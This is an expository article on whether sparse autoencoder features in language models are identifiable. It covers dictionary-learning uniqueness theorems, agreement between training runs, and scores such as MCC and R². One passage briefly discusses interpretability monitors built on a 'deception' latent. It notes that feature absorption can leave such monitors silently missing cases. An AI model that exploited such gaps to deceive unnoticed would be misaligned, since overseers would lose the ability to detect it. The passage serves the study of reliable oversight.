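# Identifiability of sparse autoencoder features and the scoring of overcomplete dictionaries

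## What does it mean for a sparse autoencoder feature to be identified?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, use SAEs mostly on language models. They often interpret each direction as one concept the model uses, such as "city in the USA" or "word that starts with S". This interpretation assumes that the directions reflect the model rather than an accident of how one SAE was trained. Statisticians treat this as a problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions leave only one possible answer, apart from differences that do not matter.

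### Activations, superposition and the autoencoder

When a language model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every word or word fragment. The vector's length, N, is the number of activation dimensions. N is 768 in Pythia-160M, a small open language model that researchers often use for interpretability experiments. Interpreting the vector one entry, or neuron, at a time works badly because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

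The usual explanation has two parts. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so that the concept is present to the degree that the vector extends along that direction. Superposition is the further idea that the network holds more concepts than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap slightly. At most N directions can be mutually perpendicular in N dimensions, so beyond that number a reading of one concept picks up some interference from others. The interference stays tolerable if only a few concepts are active at once. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe the resulting hope: if concepts are linear and sparse, an SAE should be able to recover them in spite of the overlap. (They go on to show that it can still fail.)

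An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation vector and z is the code, a list of K numbers, one for each unit of the hidden layer. These units are called latents. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Each direction is called an atom, and the atoms together form the dictionary. A feature is a latent together with its atom. The vector b is a learned offset, though some versions use separate offsets for the encoder and the decoder.

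The function σ keeps the code sparse. In the older design σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_K|).

The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the code and pushes most latents to zero. A larger λ makes the code sparser but worsens reconstruction. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty because it keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. Many designs add an auxiliary term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. No part of the loss refers to concepts, so using an SAE to find them relies on the assumption that the concepts a network uses also give the sparse description of its activations with the lowest loss.

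### The same up to what?

Suppose activation space has two dimensions, and the network uses two factors (true underlying variables): "French" along (1, 0) and "legal text" along (0, 1). A French contract produces the activation (3, 2). An SAE with these atoms gives it the code (3, 2). Another SAE might list the atoms in the opposite order and make the "French" atom twice as long, so that its atoms are (0, 1) and (2, 0) and its code is (2, 1.5). The two SAEs are equivalent accounts of the network. If all the solutions that fit the data differ only in the order and scale of their atoms, the features are identifiable up to permutation and scaling.

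If latents may take negative values, the atoms (1, 1) and (1, −1) also reconstruct every activation perfectly, and the contract gets the code (2.5, 0.5). But their latents stand for "French plus legal" and "French minus legal", which is a different claim about what the network represents. Sparsity is the only reason to prefer the original atoms, since a French novel at (3, 0) needs one active latent with them and two with the rotated ones. Sparsity helps only if the proportion of French to legal text varies across inputs. If the two always appeared together in the same proportion, a single atom along (3, 2) would describe every input, and no amount of data could separate the two factors.

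Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, put the general definition this way. An unknown process turns factors into observations, an encoder turns observations into a code, and the encoder identifies the factors up to a class of transformations if the two steps together amount to a transformation in that class. They illustrate three standard classes with an electrical circuit whose factors are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V:

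- Permutation and scaling: the code is, for instance, (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V), possibly in another order.
- Elementwise nonlinear: each latent is a smooth invertible function of one factor, such as R³ in place of R.
- Affine: the code is an invertible matrix times the factors, plus a constant, so that every latent may mix all four.

An affine code loses no information, but its individual latents need not correspond to individual factors, so identifiability up to an affine map is too weak a standard for SAEs. If a network had as many factors as dimensions and represented them linearly, its raw neurons would already be an affine code for the factors, and an SAE that achieved no more would have added nothing. People want to claim that SAE features are identified up to permutation and scaling. Most implementations fix every atom at unit length, so in practice only the order remains undetermined, along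 with the sign where latents can be negative.

### Truth, agreement and the right units

So far "identified" has meant that the features match true factors, but the SAE literature also uses the word for agreement between training runs. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) names these two ideas separately. Structural identifiability means that training always recovers a particular component of the process that generated the data. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training gives the same representation, whether or not it is correct. Even statistical identifiability, the weaker property, depends on which differences between representations are ignored. The paper reports the average mismatch between two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M as a fraction of the spread of the representations. The mismatch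 was 0.219 when only a reordering of the neurons was allowed and 0.131 when the best linear map was allowed, so the two networks are more alike in the information they represent than in the axes that carry it.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines an SAE as identifiable if perfect reconstruction of the superposed activations implies perfect recovery of the true factors, up to reordering and zero padding. The padding allows for spare latents, which should stay at zero. This is the property most SAE users care about, but nobody can check it directly in a real language model because the true factors are unknown.

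*Agreement between runs.* For that reason Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define identifiability by comparing an SAE with a retrained copy of itself. Take two SAEs with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′, trained independently on data from the same source. Their Definition 3.1 calls the model nearly identifiable, in the limit of infinite data, if some reordering Π of the latents (with sign flips allowed) satisfies

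‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D.

Because atoms have unit length, some finite ε_D exists for any pair of dictionaries. The definition is therefore informative only to the extent that the two tolerances are small, and it works better as a scale than as a pass-or-fail test for SAEs.

The definition has a separate condition for the codes because two SAEs can share a dictionary and still encode the same input differently. For example, a dictionary might contain the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and two more in the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). The activation (3, 3) is three times the first atom plus three times the second, but it is also (2, 1) plus (1, 2). Both decompositions are exact and use two latents each, but they have no latent in common. Nelson and colleagues prove that such dictionaries also exist at realistic sizes, so comparing only the atoms can overstate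 how similar two SAEs are.

They call agreement between runs a prerequisite for matching the true features. If every run lands within ε of the true features, any two runs lie within 2ε of each other, so two runs that lie far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But runs can also agree and be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time. Feature absorption may be such a mistake. It occurs when a general latent fails to fire where it should because a more specific latent already represents the same information. In the motivating example of *A is for Absorption*, a latent for "starts with S" does not fire on the word "short" because a latent for "short" already encodes the first letter. Absorption could recur in every run because training favors sparsity, and using one active latent is sparser than using two.

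The prerequisite argument also assumes that both runs are meant to recover all the factors. Joshi and colleagues extend their definition so that an encoder can identify a subset of the factors when the number of latents differs from the number of factors. Two SAEs with room for half of the factors might each recover a different half perfectly, and they would then disagree without either being wrong. The dictionaries must therefore be large enough to hold every factor before we can safely conclude, as Nelson and colleagues do, that two SAEs which uncover different candidate mechanisms cannot both be correct. When the dictionaries are smaller, disagreement is weaker evidence against them.

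Both comparisons rely on the assumption that there is a correct list of units to find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) question this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but both reconstruct the data, and it is unclear which has the correct units.

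In this example, the six seem to be the real factors and the nine compounds, because somebody built the example from colours and shapes. Nothing guarantees that a real network has a similarly privileged set of factors. In the circuit of Joshi and colleagues, voltage is current times resistance, and resistance depends on temperature, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A list of all four describes the circuit correctly, and so does a list of temperature and current alone. Which list is appropriate depends on what the description is for, and cannot be determined from the representation alone. Feature splitting, in which one concept is spread over several more specific latents (such as "math" over "algebra" and "geometry"), is the common form of this problem in SAEs. Whether it counts as an error depends on the level of detail chosen as the ground truth.

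### Two senses of "overcomplete"

The word "overcomplete" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In work on SAEs, it usually means that there are more latents than activation dimensions (K > N). *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way, and nearly every SAE is overcomplete in this sense. For example, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4000 features. In work on disentanglement, the older project of learning representations whose coordinates each track one factor, it means that there are more latents than factors (K > d), which is how Joshi and colleagues use it.

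An SAE can easily be overcomplete in one sense and not in the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that SAEs on language models are "almost certainly" narrower than the number of underlying factors, d, because even extremely wide ones still seem to miss some. This is an inference, since nobody has counted the factors, and d may not have a single value if the right level of detail is itself open. But it fits *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, 2026), which describes the features extracted from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet as an incomplete set. For a language model, the SAE's width K is therefore probably larger than the activation dimension N but smaller than d.

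| Source and data | Dimensions N | Latents K | Factors d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, synthetic | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Nelson and colleagues, synthetic | 768 | 4096 | 4096 |
| Nelson and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 768 | 4096 | unknown |
| Anthropic, one layer of a small model | 512 | over 4000 | unknown |
| Chanin and colleagues, smallest synthetic case | 50 | 1 | 2 |

In both of the larger synthetic settings in the table, the SAE is overcomplete relative to the dimensions and has exactly as many latents as there are factors. The numbers of latents and factors probably do not match in language models.

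Comparing K with N raises different problems from comparing K with d. When K is above N, the equation x = Dz has many solutions, as with the activation (3, 3) above, and uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries address when sparsity picks out a single one. When K is above d, there are latents left over, which may duplicate or split factors, and a score that pairs each factor with one latent has more candidates to choose from. When K is below d, some factors have no latent of their own, and the question is what training does with them. A proof or experiment about one of these cases may not apply to the others.

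Researchers can only score an SAE against factors for which they have labels. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues looked for 26 factors, one for each first letter of a word, in public SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Such an SAE has far more latents than there are labeled factors, but it may well have too few to capture everything the network represents.

### What depends on it

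People who apply SAEs work with individual named features. To steer a model, they turn one latent up or down and expect a specific change in behaviour. Song and colleagues point out that steering, unlearning (removing some knowledge or skill) and removing bias all presuppose that the targeted feature is well defined. They add that if a new training run yields new features, somebody has to label them all over again. The most difficult case they raise is an SAE trained on private data, where outsiders see only the features and their explanations. Recurrence across runs is then one of the few signs that a feature reflects the data rather than the random starting point.

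These uses do not all need the same kind of identifiability. Someone who steers a model can test the effect of a latent directly, and if the intervention works, it hardly matters whether another SAE would have found the same atom. Leask and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, giving up on canonical units for now and choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Oversight requires more, because a monitor based on a "deception" latent is only useful if the latent fires whenever the model deceives. A latent with absorbed exceptions does not meet this requirement, yet it looks reliable on most of the examples anyone would think to inspect.

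Scientific claims require the most identifiability. A claim that a model uses a certain concept to compute an answer is about the model, so it should not change when somebody retrains the SAE with a different random seed. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for such work. Even if all runs agreed fully, the features might not play the role in the network's computation that their labels suggest, and Templeton acknowledges that there are no rigorous methods yet for testing that.

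## When is a sparse dictionary unique in theory?

An SAE depends on sparsity for identification, because a linear decoder alone leaves the features completely open. Suppose a dictionary D and codes z reconstruct every activation, so that x = Dz. For any invertible K × K matrix M,

x = Dz = (DM⁻¹)(Mz),

and the dictionary DM⁻¹ with the codes Mz fits exactly as well. Replacing "French" and "legal text" by their sum and difference was one choice of M.

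A nonlinear decoder makes the problem worse. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* that infinitely many nonlinear maps can turn any data into statistically independent components, so independence doesn't single out the true factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any independent, continuously distributed factors, infinitely many invertible maps mix every factor into every coordinate and leave the data distribution unchanged.

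Independence alone doesn't identify the factors behind a dataset if the decoder can be any nonlinear function. Suppose we stretch each of two independent factors until its distribution is a standard Gaussian, rotate the plane by 45 degrees, and undo the two stretches. Each new variable then depends on both factors. The new variables are still independent and have the original distributions, because a rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of two independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that first reverses these steps generates exactly the same data from the new variables, so no amount of data can settle which pair is the true one. Identifying the factors therefore requires further assumptions. For an SAE, these are that the decoder is linear and that few latents are active at once.

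### Three directions in a plane

Take a plane (N = 2) and three unit-length atoms at 120 degrees to one another:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

If a dictionary has three atoms and each input activates exactly one latent, with a positive value, then every activation lies on one of three rays, one along each atom. Another three-atom dictionary can reconstruct these activations with one active latent each only if it also has an atom along every ray. One sample from each ray is therefore enough to determine the dictionary up to order and scale, even though K > N.

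If two latents can be active at a time, again with non-negative values, the activations fill the whole plane. Someone who knows the dictionary can still work out the code of every point. The three atoms sum to zero, so any two codes for the same point differ by a multiple of (1, 1, 1), and only one of these codes is non-negative with at least one zero. The point (1, 1), for example, has the code (1.58, 1.15, 0).

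But the data no longer determine the dictionary. The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, −0.71) also divide the plane into three wedges, and every point is a non-negative combination of the two atoms that border its wedge. With this dictionary, the point (1, 1) has the code (1, 1, 0). Any three directions that surround the origin give zero error with at most two active latents. An L1 penalty would favour the dictionary with the smallest codes on average, but that dictionary may not be the one that generated the data.

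A sparse dictionary seems to be unique only if the data leave part of the space empty. For example, if three linearly independent atoms span three dimensions and two are active at a time, the data lie on three planes. Each atom points along the line where two of the planes meet, so anyone who finds the planes can recover the atoms.

### The spark condition and the witness set

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turned this idea into a general theorem. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero, and its support is the set of latents that are active. A dictionary D satisfies the spark condition at level k if no two k-sparse codes give the same output:

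Dz = Dz′ implies z = z′, for all k-sparse z and z′.

If K is at least 2k, the condition means that any 2k atoms are linearly independent. The three atoms in the plane satisfy it for k = 1 but not for k = 2. The condition allows negative values, and with those a typical point in the plane has three different codes with two active latents. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every N × K matrix satisfies the condition if N is at least the smaller of 2k and K. However, checking the condition for a particular dictionary is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

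The main theorem of Hillar and Sommer is that there is a set of k·C(K, k)² k-sparse codes that identifies every dictionary satisfying the spark condition, up to order and scale. Here C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of K. If any such dictionary turns these codes into data, every k-sparse description of those data with K atoms equals the original one up to order and scale. Song and colleagues call this set of codes a witness set.

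The proof uses a counting argument. The witness set has k·C(K, k) codes on each support, in general position, meaning that any k of them are linearly independent. A rival dictionary has only C(K, k) supports, so at least k of the samples from one original support must share a support in the rival dictionary. Those k samples span a k-dimensional subspace, so the atoms in the two supports must span that same subspace. This matches the subspaces of one dictionary with those of the other, and intersecting the subspaces, as with the planes above, eventually leaves single atoms.

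Song and colleagues state the theorem for pairs of dictionaries that both satisfy the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer's original theorem is stronger because it requires only the generating dictionary to satisfy it. This was their advance over earlier work, which also put conditions on the rival dictionary and its codes. The difference matters for SAEs because the spark condition is hard to check for a learned dictionary, and the original theorem makes that check unnecessary if the true dictionary is known to satisfy the condition.

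The witness set is very large. In Song and colleagues' synthetic experiment, K is 16 and k is 3, so there are C(16, 3) = 560 supports and the theorem requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 samples. They used 50,000, about 5% of that, so the theorem they cite doesn't cover their experiment. However, a probabilistic version in the same 2011 paper does cover it.

| Choice of samples | What the guarantee covers | Samples for K = 16, k = 3 |
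|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer: constructed codes, 1,680 on each of 560 supports | every dictionary with the spark condition | 940,800 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar: constructed codes, 1,121 on each of 16 supports | every dictionary with the spark condition | 17,936 |
| Hillar and Sommer: random values, 4 on each of 560 supports | one given dictionary, with probability one | 2,240 |
| Hillar and Sommer: random values on random supports | one given dictionary, with probability 95% | 44,800 |

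The random version needs fewer samples because it only has to work for one given dictionary, whereas the witness set has to work for every dictionary at once. Even 44,800 samples is more than necessary. Fifty thousand random draws average about 89 samples per support, and the chance that any support receives fewer than four is negligible.

None of these counts is achievable at the size of a real SAE. Nelson and colleagues train an SAE on Pythia-160M with 4096 latents, 40 of them active, which allows about 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports, but the training run has only 512 million activations. However, the theorems give only sufficient conditions. Hillar and Sommer leave open how far the bounds can be lowered and note that computer experiments succeed with less data. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in small simulations their counting argument almost always works with a small fraction of the number needed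 for the guarantee.

The spark condition isn't necessary for recovering the dictionary either. Garfinkle and Hillar give a five-dimensional example whose atoms are the coordinate directions e₁ to e₅ and a sixth atom, v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. Since v − e₁ = e₃ + e₅, two different 2-sparse codes give the same output and the condition fails. But if only neighbouring atoms are ever active together, counting v as the neighbour of both e₅ and e₁, then e₃ and e₅ never occur as a pair. The collision therefore never arises in the data, and the dictionary is still recoverable.

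The same paper also covers dictionaries whose number of atoms, K, differs from the number of factors, d. If K is above d, the theorem still guarantees that some atoms are correct, but the guaranteed number falls quickly as K grows. For example, if 16 factors are arranged in a circle and three neighbouring ones are active at a time, one extra atom reduces the guarantee from 16 correct atoms to 14, and eight extra atoms reduce it to none. This is a worst case, and an actual SAE might do much better. If K is below d, the theorem implies that no k-sparse fit can have small error. It therefore guarantees nothing about the atoms of an SAE that is narrower than the number of factors, which is probably the usual situation in language models.

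### From the theorem to TopK SAEs

Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs can be consistent because their training objective encourages the conditions of the theorem. The TopK step makes every code k-sparse, and training reduces the reconstruction error, ideally to zero. The encoder E should also recover a code z from its reconstruction Dz, so that E(Dz) = z, which they call the round-trip property. If this property holds for every k-sparse code, the spark condition follows, because Dz = Dz′ implies z = E(Dz) = E(Dz′) = z′.

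Sparsity holds by construction, but a real SAE's reconstruction error is far from zero, so a uniqueness theorem that assumes exact reconstruction does not directly apply. For example, the standard TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to unit length.

Zero reconstruction error doesn't guarantee the round-trip property. The SAE's loss compares x with D·E(x), so it measures encoding followed by decoding. The round-trip property concerns decoding followed by encoding, and it must hold for every k-sparse code, including codes that the encoder never produces. At zero error it does hold for the codes that the encoder produces, because x = D·E(x) implies E(D·E(x)) = E(x). That isn't enough for the spark condition, as the earlier dictionary with atoms along (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows. An encoder that always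 uses the first two atoms reconstructs every point of the plane and passes the round-trip test on all its own codes, but (3, 3) has another code that uses the other two atoms.

Nelson and colleagues point out that the commonly used ReLU and TopK functions restrict active latents to positive values. An encoder that uses them cannot return a code with negative entries, so the round trip from code to data and back can hold only for non-negative codes. This weaker property does not guarantee a unique dictionary, as the three atoms at 120 degrees show. With two active latents, an ideal encoder for those atoms would reconstruct every point and complete every non-negative round trip, but any other three directions around the origin would also fit the data.

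The argument is easier to repair for synthetic data than for language models. If the data come from a dictionary that satisfies the spark condition, and cover its supports well enough, Hillar and Sommer's original theorem requires only that the SAE's code be k-sparse and its error be zero, so the round trip is unnecessary. For language model activations, nobody knows whether such a dictionary exists. The theorem also applies only to solutions that fit the data perfectly, and it doesn't establish whether training finds one.

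### Restricted isometry

The spark condition has no margin for error. Two atoms five degrees apart are linearly independent, so they can satisfy it, but their endpoints are only 0.087 apart. If each of two SAEs may miss an activation of unit length by 0.05, one can use the first atom and the other the second. The restricted isometry property (RIP) measures how much room there is. A dictionary has the property at level δ if, for every k-sparse code z,

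(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

When δ is small, combinations of a few atoms behave almost as if the atoms were perpendicular, and the length of the output stays close to the length of the code. For the three atoms at 120 degrees, δ is ½ for any two and 1 for all three, since the code (1, 1, 1) produces zero.

To see what this gives, suppose z and z′ both reconstruct x with an error of at most ε. Then D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so if the property holds for 2k-sparse codes with δ below 1,

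‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ).

The two codes must be close, and they coincide if the error is zero. Like the spark condition, RIP is impractical to check directly because it covers every possible combination of atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore use an approximate version (aRIP), which requires the two inequalities only on unions of two supports that the SAE produces. This fits the example with v above, where the harmful combination never occurred. However, the guarantee holds only for the distribution of data on which the supports were observed.

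### A stable dictionary can leave the codes open

The inequality above assumes that both SAEs share a well-conditioned dictionary. Theorem 3.2 of Nelson and colleagues shows what can go wrong when the shared dictionary is badly conditioned. The theorem's dictionary begins with k perpendicular atoms e₁, …, e_k. Two more atoms point in the directions e_{k−1} + κe_k and κe_{k−1} + e_k for some κ between 0 and 1, and all the remaining atoms lie in the span of the first k. With k = 2 and κ = ½, the two extra atoms are the (2, 1) and (1, 2) of the earlier example.

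Any reconstruction in this span has one code that uses e_{k−1} and e_k and another that uses the extra pair instead. So for any continuous SAE encoder, a second continuous encoder gives the same reconstructions with a different set of active latents, as long as some inputs have a component in that plane.

The dictionary in the proof is far from realistic. In a Pythia-sized example, all 4096 atoms would lie in a 40-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional activation space, so the SAE could reconstruct only activations near that subspace. The second encoder might also be too complicated for an SAE's simple encoder to approximate. The theorem therefore shows that stable atoms don't guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show how often trained SAEs have this problem.

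### Near-identifiability with an approximate isometry

Theorem 3.6 of Nelson and colleagues is the positive counterpart. It concerns two SAEs of equal size whose reconstruction errors never exceed ε. Under the assumptions below, there is a way of pairing the atoms, with signs sᵢ, such that

‖dᵢ − sᵢd′ᵢ‖ ≤ 2(1 + 2/α)η for every atom dᵢ and its partner d′ᵢ,

where η = 2√k·ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

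The constant ζ measures how varied the codes on each support are. The codes satisfy a similar bound, and both differences go to zero as ε does, with everything else held constant.

The proof resembles the one by Hillar and Sommer, with an added assumption for each step that noise could break. The first step is to take a support S of one SAE and find k inputs that use S, have codes pointing in k clearly different directions, and share a support T in the other SAE. The assumption of diverse codes guarantees that such inputs exist. Because both SAEs reconstruct these inputs with little error, the subspace spanned by the atoms in S must nearly coincide with the subspace for T. The aRIP assumption keeps the subspaces of different supports at an angle to each other, so S cannot match two supports in the other SAE equally well.

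A further assumption, richness, extends the matching from subspaces to single atoms. For every atom, there must be two observed supports that have only that atom in common. The corresponding supports in the other SAE then also share exactly one atom, which is the first atom's partner. If two atoms always fired together, no pair of supports could separate them. The theorem also assumes that activations have bounded length and that codes are the least-squares fit on their own supports.

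The diversity assumption was originally too weak. After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues rewrote the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with assistance from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Their first version required one varied batch of k codes on each support. But the codes in the batch must also share a support in the other SAE, and a single batch might be split over several. The corrected assumption requires the codes on each support to fill a region of positive volume, which ensures that some varied batch also shares a support in the other SAE. Lean has checked the argument from that batch onward, but the step from the new assumption to the batch has only been proved by hand. Rewriting the proofs also showed that the bounds don't need the least-squares assumption.

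How small must the error be? The theorem requires

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)).

With k = 40, activations of unit length and δ = 0, the most favourable case, the codes have length at most about 1. So ζ cannot exceed about 1, and the limit on ε is at most about 0.007. The squared error of 0.166 on Pythia-160M corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4, roughly sixty times that limit. The actual limit is far lower, because the lemma that supplies ζ divides a volume by the number of possible supports, about 3 × 10⁹⁶, and in effect raises the result to the 40th power, which leaves ζ below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

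These numbers don't show that real SAEs are unstable, since the proof allows for the worst case at every step. In one synthetic run by Nelson and colleagues, separately trained dictionaries matched almost perfectly at about five times the most favourable limit. But the theorem cannot serve as an error bar for a trained SAE. It shows which properties matter, and that agreement follows in the limit if all of them hold.

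Theorem 3.6 is about agreement between SAEs, and Nelson and colleagues explicitly don't claim that an SAE satisfying it recovers the true factors. If the true dictionary took the place of one of the two SAEs, the theorem would imply recovery, but only if the number of factors equals K and the factors satisfy the assumptions. The richness assumption is doubtful here. If the network has one factor for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", every support that contains "short" also contains "starts with S", so no two supports share only "short". Feature absorption occurs with nested factors like these, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

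### Are trained dictionaries well enough conditioned?

Almost every dictionary of a realistic shape satisfies the spark condition, since 768 dimensions are far more than the 80 that k = 40 requires. The size of δ on the supports that occur is an open question. Nelson and colleagues estimate it from the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the atoms in a support of size 2k. They report the eigenvalues' average squared distance from 1, the value every eigenvalue would have if the atoms were perpendicular.

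For random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the expected average is (2k − 1)/N = 79/768, or about 0.10, and the measured values on synthetic data with random atoms were between 0.098 and 0.106. The average was 0.183 for the standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M and 0.163 on the vision model DINOv2, so atoms that fire together in a real SAE are less well separated than random ones. But the average is a poor guide to δ, because δ depends on the eigenvalue farthest from 1. One eigenvalue of zero among 80 makes two codes indistinguishable and adds only 0.0125 to the average.

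Bad cases can be expected because SAEs with non-negative latents often learn pairs of nearly opposite atoms. They need the second atom to represent the negative end of a direction. If one atom is active on one input and its opposite is active on another, the union of the two supports contains both, and δ is close to 1.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, by Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), examines a wider range of published dictionaries, though with a different measure. The study covers 40 released decoder matrices. (The abstract counts 24 from SAEs and 16 from ordinary layers of a language model, while the introduction describes all 40 as SAEs.) For each atom it computes the leverage

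hᵢ = dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dᵢ,

which is low when many other atoms crowd the same directions. The interference that the best linear readout of latent i picks up from the others is 1/hᵢ − 1. Averaged over the dictionary, the interference is lowest when all atoms have equal leverage, and the study reports how far each dictionary exceeds that minimum.

Random dictionaries of the same shapes came within 0.05% of the minimum, while all 40 released matrices exceeded it by 0.55% to 20%. In ten layers, Borobia and colleagues also compared SAEs with ones trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of the model. The SAEs trained on the random copy stayed within 0.65% of the minimum. The crowding therefore seems to come from what the language model has learned and not from SAE training itself.

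This finding bears on uniqueness only indirectly, because leverage concerns linear readout, whereas the uniqueness theorems allow any method of finding the code. Equal leverage also does not imply uniqueness. The three atoms at 120 degrees have equal leverage and reach the minimum exactly, but they fail the spark condition at k = 2. Both sets of measurements suggest that trained dictionaries are more crowded than random ones. Random matrices satisfy RIP with high probability if N is large enough relative to k·log(K/k), but we can't assume the same of trained dictionaries, so their conditioning needs a separate check. Checking any one pair of observed supports takes little compute, since it requires only the eigenvalues of a matrix with at most 2k rows, but Theorem 3.6 requires the bound to hold for every pair.

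## How do disentanglement scores compare learned features with known factors?

When researchers know the true factors, either because they generated the data or because they labelled a set of real inputs, they can check directly whether an SAE has recovered them. They run n inputs through the SAE and compare each input's code, z₁, …, z_K, with its factor values, y₁, …, y_d. Most scores in use come from disentanglement research or from independent component analysis (ICA), the older problem of separating mixed signals into independent sources.

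### Matching latents to factors

The activation MCC (mean correlation coefficient) takes three steps. The first is to compute the correlation C between every factor and every latent over the n inputs. The second is to pair each factor with a different latent, so that the absolute correlations of the pairs add up to as much as possible. The third is to average over the pairs:

MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σⱼ |C(yⱼ, z_π(j))|,

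where π(j) is the latent paired with factor j. The absolute value means that a latent with its sign flipped still counts as a match.

The Hungarian algorithm, also called the Munkres algorithm, finds the best pairing of factors with latents exactly and in reasonable time. Taking the highest correlation first can miss this pairing. Suppose factor A correlates 0.7 with latent 1 and 0.6 with latent 2, while factor B correlates 0.6 with latent 1 and 0.1 with latent 2. Pairing A with latent 1 leaves B with latent 2, for an average of 0.4. The other pairing averages 0.6, which is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

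Two versions are common, one using Pearson correlation and the other Spearman. Pearson correlation is 1 or −1 only if the latent is a multiple of the factor plus a constant, so the Pearson version tests for identifiability up to permutation and scaling. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it is 1 for any increasing function of the factor. For example, if a factor is standard Gaussian and the latent is its cube, the Pearson correlation is 0.77 and the Spearman correlation is 1. Joshi and colleagues therefore assign the Spearman version to the elementwise nonlinear class.

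Even the Spearman form requires the latent to consistently rise or fall with the factor. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* with SlowVAE, a model that learns factors from pairs of neighbouring video frames. One of their datasets contains hearts, ellipses and squares, with the shape coded as a number. SlowVAE separated the three shapes more clearly than a rival method, but its correlation for shape was much lower because it placed them in a different order from the labels. Treating each category as its own factor avoids the problem, as with the 26 first-letter factors in *A is for Absorption*.

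The average also doesn't show which factors the latents recovered. Klindt and colleagues report the individual correlations for outlines of pedestrians from street videos. SlowVAE's matched latents had correlations of 0.95 with vertical position, 0.81 with horizontal position and 0.95 with size, and no latent correlated above 0.10 with a factor it wasn't matched to. For the rival method, the matched correlations were 0.66, 0.69 and 0.53, and one latent correlated almost as strongly with the wrong factor (0.48) as with its own (0.53). The averages, about 0.90 and 0.63, don't show this mixing, so the whole correlation matrix is worth checking when it is small enough.

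### Reading the factors from the whole code

MCC is a pairwise score, meaning that it compares one latent with one factor at a time. A linear R² uses all the latents together. For each factor, one fits a linear regression that predicts yⱼ from the whole code and computes, preferably on inputs left out of the fit,

R²ⱼ = 1 − Σ(yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² / Σ(yⱼ − ȳⱼ)².

Here ŷⱼ is the prediction, ȳⱼ is the factor's mean, and both sums run over the inputs. The score is the average over factors. It reaches 1 if every factor is a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant, so it targets the affine class and can't detect mixing.

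*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) reports R, the square root of R², because R is never below the Pearson MCC. This holds on the data used to fit the regression, which could always use the matched latent alone, and adding the other latents can't worsen its fit. R² can be below the MCC. For example, a single latent that correlates 0.9 with its factor gives an MCC of 0.9 and an R² of 0.81. Comparing MCC with R² directly could therefore lead someone to conclude, wrongly, that the pairwise match was better than the joint prediction.

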